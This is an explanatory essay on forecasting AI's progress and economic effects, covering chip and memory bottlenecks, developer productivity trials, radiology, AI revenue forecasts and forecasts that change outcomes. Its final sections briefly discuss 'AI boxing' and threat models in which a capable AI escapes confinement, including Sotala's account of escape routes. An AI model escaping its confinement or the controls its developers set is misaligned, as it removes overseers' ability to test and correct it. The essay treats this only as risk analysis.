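People now mention high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data, more often than any other limit. Before that, they pointed to packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, which was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging eased when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity, and memory then became scarce. In May 2026 the three large memory suppliers were effectively sold out,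 some customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. The most advanced processor manufacturing may be the next bottleneck. AI used only about 11% of that capacity in 2024 and 2025, so chip designers could outbid phone makers for more, but newer AI chips will need a larger share.

The shortage has been expensive. Microsoft's plan to spend $190 billion in its 2026 financial year included about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*.

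Yet output has continued to grow rapidly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026, updated in November) describes memory as perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, but also reports that the computing capacity added each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Companies would presumably have bought more chips if they could, so a shortage can hold growth below what buyers want and still leave it very fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so it should have grown more slowly than computing capacity if memory were the main obstacle to running agents.

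Electricity might become a tighter limit. By late 2025, AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but if computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months (about 2.5-fold growth a year), power needs will still rise by about 80% a year.

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that land and energy rules and construction times would slow the growth in chips. That slowdown has not yet appeared in the figures for added capacity. Growth in training runs had already slowed by the time GPT-5 came out, but mainly because reinforcement learning was a better use of the money.

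The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the cost of computation will slow progress. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. If error is proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where C is computation, then a is about 0.05, and ten times the computation reduces the error by only 11%. But small reductions in error can matter a lot. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as the barely coherent GPT-2, an increase that would cut the error by only 37% under the same formula.

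In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord wrote that developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much computation as pretraining, and then roughly tenfold again. He expected a bit of a slowdown in 2026 and an "appreciable slowing" from 2027, unless someone found a new way to scale. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, a 2025 post from Redwood Research, predicted that growth in computation would start slowing only after about four years.

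There is little sign of a slowdown so far, though forecasts of one in 2027 could still prove right. Globaia reports that METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, though METR warned that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Cost has not stopped the companies either. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

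Ord also argued that benchmarks overstate recent progress, because reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks that have checkable answers and that companies care about. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, even though two of them led its capabilities index. If Ord is right, progress could slow on other kinds of work while benchmark scores keep rising.

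For each limit, some observations would be much stronger evidence than a report of shortages or high prices.

| Possible limit | What would show that it is binding |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | Computing capacity grows much more slowly while memory prices keep rising; falling prices would point to weak demand instead |
| Electricity | Companies leave finished chips in storage because they cannot get power for them |
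| Cost of running models | The best scores keep rising when money is no object, but stop rising at a fixed cost per task |
| Reinforcement learning | Progress on the capabilities index falls back towards 8 points a year while developers keep spending more on training |
| Human-written text | Larger pretraining runs stop improving results on tasks that no program can check |

A slowdown would take time to confirm. If the index went back to its old rate, the best score after a year would be only about 7 points below the faster trend, and the uncertainty range for a single leading model can be 8 points wide. Forecasters will probably need results from several models, over a year or more, to tell a real limit from a disappointing release.

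## From capable models to economic effects

Rapid progress in AI models need not mean rapid change in the economy. Forecasters who were right about what the models could do have overestimated some productivity gains and underestimated how much customers would pay.

### Why a large speed-up can have a small effect

A benchmark score concerns tasks that a model can attempt. Most jobs also include tasks that it can't do, or that people won't let it do, and those take as long as before. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay, so the project takes 28 hours and goes about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the speed-up of the whole job is

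1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computing in 1967. With p = 0.8, the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 5, because 20 hours would remain even if AI did the rest instantly.

The slowest necessary step matters more as the other steps get faster. The 20 hours of human work were a fifth of the original project but are 71% of the shorter one. Making the AI's part another ten times faster would cut the project from 28 hours to 20.8, while doubling the speed of the human part would cut it to 18. Benchmarks are mostly evidence about s, so a forecaster who looks only at them may wrongly expect a large effect from the next model when p has hardly changed.

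The formula leaves out the new work that AI creates, such as writing instructions and checking answers. If AI halves the 20 minutes of typing in an hour-long task but adds 15 minutes of checking, the task takes 65 minutes. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of work, although people often do more of something when it becomes quicker.

### A trial that measured a slowdown

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together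 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The size of the measured slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone had forecast. METR had described the study to the outside experts in detail and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts.

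The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, and even after finishing, they still believed it had saved them time. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking for information, and more time prompting, waiting and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

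METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR regards the data as unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR also paid less than in the first trial, $50 an hour instead of $150. Since the missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, METR thinks the true gain was larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by an outsider, estimates speed-ups between 5% and 25% depending on the context. The higher estimates rest on assumptions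 that the analyst chose to favour large gains.

The experts' forecast was clearly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but it may be roughly right for later ones. Someone who assumed the first trial's result would continue to hold would probably have been too pessimistic about 2026.

METR has since used surveys as well. In May 2026 it asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced with it. The two can differ because people with AI may take on tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR calls surveys flawed but useful, and its own trial is a good reason for caution about self-reported gains.

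### From written code to used software

Developers usually submit changes to a program as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this process changed at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its gains are probably closer to an upper bound than to a typical result.

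The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, so the company reached its goal, though only in the tenth month. Not all of the increase was due to AI. He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using other developers at the company in the same months to remove company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold, though some other statistical methods gave smaller gains. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept growing with use. The gain was much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, which fits METR's view that AI helps less with large, old projects.

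The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, and each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites more worrying figures from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering work. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

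*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the effect through to finished software. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows their combined effect.

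| Measure of output | Output after adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero means a fixed recipe, in which more flour without more eggs makes no more cake. They estimate 0.25 for AI output and human effort, so extra code is worth little without extra human work. For a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, let A be the AI's contribution and H the human effort. Output is then

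((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3).

Multiplying A by 2.8 while H stays the same raises output by 24%. Increasing A without limit raises it by only 26%.

Released software may still go unused. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users need time to find them, and the data cannot show which. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

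The gap between use and output appears in a third dataset. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code output by only 3.6%.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though according to Inside Story he added that it might take ten. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans separates the prediction about reading scans, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training, which also depended on many things outside that expertise.

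Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their number in the United States has grown by about 10% over the decade. In 2025, average pay was $571,000 and training programmes offered a record 1,208 places. Employers had 7,469 open job postings in May 2026.

Hinton was at least partly right about the technology. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. American regulators have since cleared more than 700 radiology models, but most detect a single condition in one type of image. Their accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals whose data the developers did not use. Mousa mentions one model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

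Doctors may also work differently with software than researchers expect. In early trials, software helped doctors find more cancers on mammograms, and by 2010 American doctors used it to help read about 74% of them. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using the software performed 20% more biopsies without finding any more cancer. Some doctors seemed to look less carefully when the software marked nothing.

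Law and insurance also limited the role of AI. In the United States, the developer of a model that works without a doctor must show that the model will reject any scan it cannot read reliably, such as a blurry one. Many malpractice insurers do not cover diagnoses that no doctor has checked. Medicare and Medicaid, the country's main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

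Reading scans is also only part of the job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors. With p = 0.36, even instant and perfect image reading would make a radiologist only about 1.6 times as productive. A reader of Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. Someone who spends 90% of her time that way could become at most 10 times as productive.

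Cheaper scans also increased demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one hospital found that radiologists could handle 27% more X-rays and 98% more CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs as a result, and Americans had 60% more scans per insured patient in 2008 than in 2000.

CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that Hinton has since told the *New York Times* that he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. Even if he had correctly forecast how well AI reads scans, he would have been wrong to infer from that how many radiologists hospitals need.

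People often cite radiology because the prediction about it failed so clearly, so it doesn't represent jobs in general. Mousa points out that machines make 94% of content-moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Software development has no equivalent of the rules that require a licensed physician. General models that can interpret many kinds of scan could also change radiology.

### The revenue that forecasters did not expect

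Customers began paying for AI much faster than the example of radiology would suggest. The median forecast in the AI Digest's survey put the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI points out that the survey's respondents probably expected faster near-term AI progress than almost anyone else.

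Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, missed by nearly as much. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she had expected about $17 billion and had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks. People are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low as well.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Latest figure |
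|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110 billion | Not yet resolved |
| Todd | Leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Not yet resolved |

The figure for Anthropic is Todd's, and he gives it only as a rough one.

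Cotra gave revenue a 20% chance of falling below $60 billion and a 20% chance of exceeding $300 billion. Such a wide range is a sensible response to having been so wrong the year before. Todd's median may show the opposite error, because revenue would have to grow more than sevenfold in 2026 to reach it, if he means roughly the same companies as the survey did.

### Why the revenue forecasts were too low

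The survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains part of the miss. Applying Cotra's growth rate to the more accurate figure of $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer. Cotra had also confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but she realised that this made no difference because she must have multiplied the survey's figure by a growth rate. Epoch AI looked for the same confusion in 33 written explanations from respondents. Nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the yearly total, while the rest were too vague to tell.

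The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, although few companies with billions in sales grow that fast. But Cotra had heard that AI revenue was already growing three- to fourfold each year, so some forecasters seem to have assumed a slowdown without particular evidence of one.

Another possible explanation is that customers will buy cheap, adequate work from AI before it can do excellent work. Forecasters often ask when AI will match a good professional, but customers also consider the price and may have no plans to hire a professional. A shop owner who would never pay $2,000 for a translation of her website might pay $5 for a passable one, so revenue can grow quickly long before AI passes any test of professional quality.

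Even for skilled work, AI does not have to help much to be worth buying. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, reached $856 per developer a month. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, the tool pays for itself once it raises the value of her work by about 6%. Customers may also pay to make work feel easier. Many developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down, and some said the work took less effort with it.

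This explanation is plausible, but such explanations are easy to construct after the event. It also doesn't explain why revenue grew so fast in 2025 in particular. Coding agents are an obvious candidate for the cause, because developers began using them widely that year. Sales figures by task and price would help separate the demand for cheap work from the effect of better models.

### How revenue can grow without much effect on the economy

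As Todd notes, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on total output or employment. This is compatible with the surprise on revenue, because $100 billion is about 0.3% of the roughly $30 trillion of goods and services the United States produces each year, and many of the AI companies' customers are in other countries.

Revenue measures what customers spend on AI, but their output may grow much less. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, which is revenue for Anthropic, rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. When a business buys AI as a running cost, total output in the economy grows only if the business produces more or frees other inputs to produce something else. Customers can also keep paying for a tool that does not help.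 For example, Medicare paid extra for software-assisted mammograms from 2001 until 2018.

AI also assists with only a small share of work. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the actual figure was 5.7%. They therefore underestimated adoption too. But if those tasks take 5.7% of working time and AI makes them twice as fast, total productivity rises by only about 3%. Even if AI did them instantly, the gain would be 6%.

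Employment can change even less than output. A company whose developers work faster might employ fewer of them, or it might build more software, just as hospitals ordered more scans. Even when average employment changes little, particular groups can lose jobs, such as people starting their careers.

Revenue cannot keep growing this fast for long without visible effects on the economy. Annual revenue of $100 billion would reach $2.7 trillion after tripling every year for three years, or 9% of current American output. Customers would probably not spend that much without producing more or cutting other costs, including wages. A forecaster who expects revenue to keep tripling and the economy to stay the same should therefore say when revenue growth will slow or the economy will change.

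### Will AI spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow economic effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products across the economy. Methods can improve within months, but adoption takes much longer because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise their work, and lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for mistakes.

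Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI mainly with electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where errors are dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital use. They also warn that counts of users exaggerate adoption, because many people who have tried AI use it for only a small part of their work.

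Radiology and the sharp drop from commits to releases fit this argument well, but revenue fits it less well. Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 survey largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that sales show how much people are trying AI, and that the reorganisation they consider necessary has hardly begun.

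A more serious objection is that AI may be able to do much of the work of adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system can connect itself to old software, train staff and check another system's output. Better models would then increase p as well as s. If p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the ceiling on the speed-up rises from 5 to 20, and at 0.99 it is 100. Like the automated firms that Patel imagines, new companies could also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from older companies that are slow to change.

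The study by He and colleagues offers some support for this view. Human review became a bottleneck at the company, and soon after the June 2025 goal, AI systems were reviewing more pull requests than people were. A similar change at an older company might have taken years. But the company achieved this partly by accepting less human scrutiny, which a hospital or an airline may be unable to do. It also took ten months to double its output of pull requests, even with unlimited access to the tools and a staff of software engineers.

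The slow-diffusion argument therefore seems strongest for work where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires a person, and weakest for software and new companies. A single forecast for the whole economy hides this difference. Todd forecasts that AI will assist with 12% of work tasks by 2027, about twice the share at the end of 2025, which provides an early test of how quickly AI is spreading through the economy as a whole. If those tasks took 12% of working time and AI doubled their speed, productivity would be about 6% higher than without AI.

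## Forecasts that leave out how people react

A forecaster can predict a quantity correctly and still miss how people will react to it. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Gloor describes making this mistake several times, about Covid and about AI. He focused on one narrow metric and overlooked the changes it would cause in the world. He thinks he could have foreseen these developments with a little more effort, though he admits that hindsight may explain part of that impression.

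### Three developments that Gloor missed

Gloor expected countries with lockdowns to do far better against Covid than countries without them. The gap was smaller than he predicted, because many people kept their distance voluntarily. They had read about crowded hospitals and knew somebody who had caught the virus. Lockdowns therefore saved fewer lives than he would have predicted, but they also did less extra damage to the economy, since many customers would have stayed away anyway. He points out that the smaller gap therefore doesn't settle whether lockdowns were worthwhile.

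Gloor's second case is the shift in opinion after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. People who had never followed AI could now see where it was heading, and it became much easier to ask governments for serious measures against its dangers. He thinks many people who already worried about those dangers had not prepared for such a shift.

The third case is "AI boxing", which means confining a very capable system so that it cannot reach the internet. Early discussions of AI risk spent a lot of time on whether a superhuman system could escape. Instead, companies built and sold increasingly useful tools, and connected them to the internet themselves. Gloor says that if people had understood this possibility sooner, they could have started earlier on industry-wide safety tests that trigger a slowdown when a model fails.

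Gloor calls a predicted future "incongruent" if its parts could not plausibly be true together, because people would have reacted. He gives an example for each case:

- Hospitals are full of people dying of Covid and everyone knows someone infected, but people go to restaurants as usual.
- AI has become good enough for something like ChatGPT, but this alarms nobody who wasn't already worried.
- General AI turns out to be easier to build than AI that surpasses people at everything, but companies that want to make a profit don't get into the habit of releasing it widely.

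Trend extrapolation can easily produce futures like these. A forecaster may have good reasons for extending the curve for infections and, separately, the curve for restaurant visits. She can see the mistake only when she compares the two.

### Caution in an epidemic model

The Covid case is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that each infected person would infect 2.5 others if everybody were susceptible and nobody changed their behaviour. Epidemiologists call this number R₀. If z is the share of people who eventually catch the disease, the average person meets the virus R₀z times, and the chance of escaping every time is exp(−R₀z). Therefore

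z = 1 − exp(−R₀z),

which for R₀ = 2.5 gives a z of about 0.89. In this model, 89% of the population eventually catches the disease.

Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, let people reduce their contacts as deaths rise. In their simplest model, the rate of new infections is

βSI / (1 + (δ/δc)ᵏ).

β is the transmission rate without caution, S is the share of people still susceptible, I is the share who are infectious, and δ is the current death rate. Transmission falls to half of β when δ reaches δc, and k determines how abruptly people respond. With k = 1, each infected person infects R₀S / (1 + δ/δc) others on average, and the epidemic levels off when that number equals 1. Early on, S is close to 1, so 1 + δ/δc must be about equal to R₀, which is 2.5. The death rate therefore levels off at about 1.5 times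 δc, while most people are still susceptible.

The table shows rough results for a population of ten million. As in one of Weitz and colleagues' examples, 1% of infected people die, people become infectious two days after infection and stay infectious for six days, and δc is 50 deaths a day.

| Result | Nobody changes behaviour | People respond to daily deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a day at the peak | About 2,900 | About 75 |
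| Infected after one year | 89% | About 20% |
| Eventually infected | 89% | About 60% |

How much ignoring caution matters depends on what is being forecast. It makes the peak almost 40 times too high, but the eventual total only one and a half times too high. Caution fades as deaths fall, so the disease keeps spreading slowly until no more than 40% of people are susceptible. That takes years, and in practice a vaccine may arrive first.

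The same model reproduces Gloor's mistake about lockdowns. Suppose a law halves contacts, on top of whatever people do on their own. If people did nothing on their own, the law would cut the peak from about 2,900 deaths a day to about 270, so it would appear to prevent roughly 2,600 a day. If people are cautious anyway, the law cuts the level from 75 deaths a day to about 12 and prevents roughly 60 a day. The benefit is smaller still if the law mostly forbids things that cautious people had already given up.

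*The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without people's caution, using Covid deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. Each of three formulas for caution fitted the data better than a constant transmission rate in at least 18 of the 20 places. Compared with one of the models that included caution, the constant-rate model underestimated R₀ in every place, by a median of 1.26, and overestimated the share of people eventually infected, by a median of 3 percentage points. Because its rate was fixed, it fitted the later slowdown by treating the virus as less contagious than it was.

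These fits do not show how much of the caution was voluntary. Governments also closed schools and ordered people to stay at home as deaths rose, and Pant and colleagues' models treat any fall in contacts as a response to deaths. Gloor's claim about lockdowns is true only if a large part of the caution was voluntary. The study's results are consistent with this but do not test it.

A forecast that includes caution can err in the opposite direction by assuming that the caution will last. A forecaster who assumed that people would stay as careful as they were in April 2020 would have been wrong by that summer. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google's data on people's movements in 17 US states. In their simple model, people are most careful when deaths peak, but in most states people had begun to move around more before then. The model matched this pattern better once it included fatigue.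 In the model from *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026), caution reduces the share of people infected in the long run from 5.8% to 1.6%, but people drift back to normal life as infections fall and fatigue sets in.

### What carries over to AI

The same basic pattern applies to AI, where people notice something growing and their response affects what happens next. The strength of that response is also hard to predict. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* reports simulations in which it was difficult to estimate how strongly the public would respond before the first wave, even with enough data on the disease and a sound model. People had had little to react to, so the data contained almost no trace of their reaction. Anyone who tried in 2021 to forecast the public response to a capable chatbot had the same difficulty.

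Delays probably matter for both epidemics and AI. When Weitz and colleagues lengthened the average hospital stay before a death from one week to four in their model, the epidemic swung up and down more strongly, because people were reacting to deaths from infections that had happened weeks earlier. Laws on AI can take years to pass, so governments may also respond to systems that companies have already replaced.

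The epidemic model's numbers and equation don't carry over to AI. During an epidemic, people can follow the daily count of deaths and protect themselves immediately by staying home. The dangers of AI have no comparable daily count, and someone who stops using a chatbot is hardly any safer from them. Even the direction of the reaction to AI is uncertain. More deaths generally make people more careful, whereas an impressive AI model alarms some people and persuades others to invest in an even better one. The epidemic model is therefore a good reason to ask how people will react to AI, but forecasters can't use it to predict that reaction.

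### Sleepwalk bias

There is some reason to expect forecasters to underestimate people's reactions more often than they overestimate them, at least when predicting disasters. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 LessWrong post, Stefan Schubert argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how much others will do to prevent them, and assume that the world will sleepwalk into catastrophe. His examples include Marx's belief that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, predictions that resources would run out, and the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored years as two digits.

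Schubert suggests two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will stop it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts, so it can be sound even if the disaster never comes. But because people expect somebody to act, a warning is less alarming than a flat prediction of disaster. Schubert thinks this may be why people make the flat prediction.

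Readers replied with examples of disasters that people failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to resolve the crisis that led to the First World War. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, yet the crew failed to fill the lifeboats. Schubert answered that he had never claimed people always act in time, only that they sleepwalk into disaster less often than others expect. Neither side had a representative sample of predicted disasters. Such a sample would be hard to build because nobody can observe what would have happened if, for example, programmers had not fixed the Y2K bug.

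The discussion led Schubert to add five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether the disaster will happen, or the people who could prevent it can't easily see it coming. He gives the 2008 financial crisis as an example, and possibly artificial general intelligence.
- People can see the danger, but more immediate concerns seem more important, as with climate change.
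- Conflicts get in the way, or everyone hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The problem is technically harder than it first appeared.

He guesses that people do not distinguish enough between these situations. They expect about as much inaction in all of them, so they are too pessimistic about slow, visible dangers and sometimes too optimistic about fast or hidden ones.

Several of the conditions seem to hold for AI. Systems improve quickly, experts disagree about whether the worst dangers are real, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a better argument against forecasts in which nobody reacts at all than against forecasts in which people react too little. Schubert treats it as one consideration that others may outweigh. He also warns against using it as a reason to do less about existential risks, because a reassuring forecast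 can also prove wrong if it leads people to do less.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

People react to forecasts as well as to events, so stating a probability can make it wrong. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* compares this to aiming at a target that moves whenever you fire.

Suppose a government will act against some danger only if a respected forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 50% or more. The chance is 10% if the government acts and 80% if it doesn't. The forecaster then can't publish an accurate number, because any forecast of 50% or more leads the government to act, which makes the true chance 10%, and any lower forecast leads it to do nothing, which makes the true chance 80%.

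A forecast can be accurate even when people react to it, if their reaction grows gradually with the announced risk. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 60% if a forecaster announced no risk, and falls by 5 percentage points for every 10 points of risk she announces. If she announces 40%, the chance falls by 20 points to 40%, which matches her forecast.

The same essay recommends conditional predictions. In the first example, the forecaster could publish both figures, 80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts. Her statement would remain accurate whatever the government did. But only one of the two conditions will occur, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

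*A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) simulates an epidemic in which people respond to the forecast itself. When people reacted quickly to the current number of infections, the peak was about 8% lower than without any reaction. When they reacted to a forecast of the peak, it was about 12% lower, because they started sooner. An exaggerated forecast lowered the peak further, and a forecast that was too low raised it. An exaggerated forecast could therefore have a better result than an accurate one, although people might stop listening to a forecaster who always exaggerated. The percentages depend on the simulation's settings, and the simulation assumes that a forecast of a higher peak makes people more careful.

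Their real example is Imperial College London's early 2020 projection of millions of deaths if people did not practise social distancing. Britain and the United States took major national action only after its release. Deaths then stayed below the worst case, as one would expect. A forecast audit that treated the projection as unconditional would count it as a huge overestimate, although its condition was never met.

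Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its technology plans, and companies knew they would fall behind if they did not match it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues expect something similar with AI. Forecasts of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress, while forecasts of slow progress may discourage investment.

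However, a forecast of rapid AI progress can also prompt regulation that slows it down. Sarma and colleagues mention both effects but do not estimate their size, so it is impossible to say whether a bold published forecast, such as *AI 2027*, makes itself more or less likely to come true. Most forecasts probably do neither. For example, an anonymous answer to a survey question about a benchmark will hardly change how a company trains its next model. The problem is more serious for forecasts that ministers or investors read, which are often the ones people most want to score.

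### Which of Gloor's cases hold up

Gloor's Covid example is the most convincing. Weitz and colleagues built on earlier models in which awareness of a disease reduces its spread, and there were also historical precedents. Communities closed schools and banned gatherings during the 1918 influenza pandemic, and Pant and colleagues cite an estimate that greater condom use averted about 100 million HIV infections between 1990 and 2019. A careful forecaster in early 2020 therefore had good reason to ask what people would do without being ordered to. No forecaster could have known how cautious people would be or for how long, so a wide range would have been more sensible than a precise correction.

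Gloor wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had described the third case, in which companies release AI widely, in advance. But the AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala replied that something like it had always been one of his default scenarios. In 2015, he and Roman Yampolskiy had argued that companies would have strong financial reasons to replace workers with increasingly general systems. They also expected the owners of a system that only answered questions to be tempted to let it act on its own, since that would make it far more useful. They gave the example of trading programs, which make decisions too fast for a person to approve each one. A chapter that Sotala published in 2018 included a diagram showing escape as only one of several ways for an AI to get out, and as irrelevant if its owners released it. One reader replied that he had read a good portion of the book but had never seen that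 chapter.

Sotala conceded that his version lacked some details, such as companies training one widely applicable model and then releasing it, but he had predicted wide release for the right reasons. His argument was in print years before ChatGPT, which refutes Gloor's remark that nobody had seen it coming and makes the case a clearer example of a blind spot. Confinement still matters, however, because companies need it while they test unreleased models.

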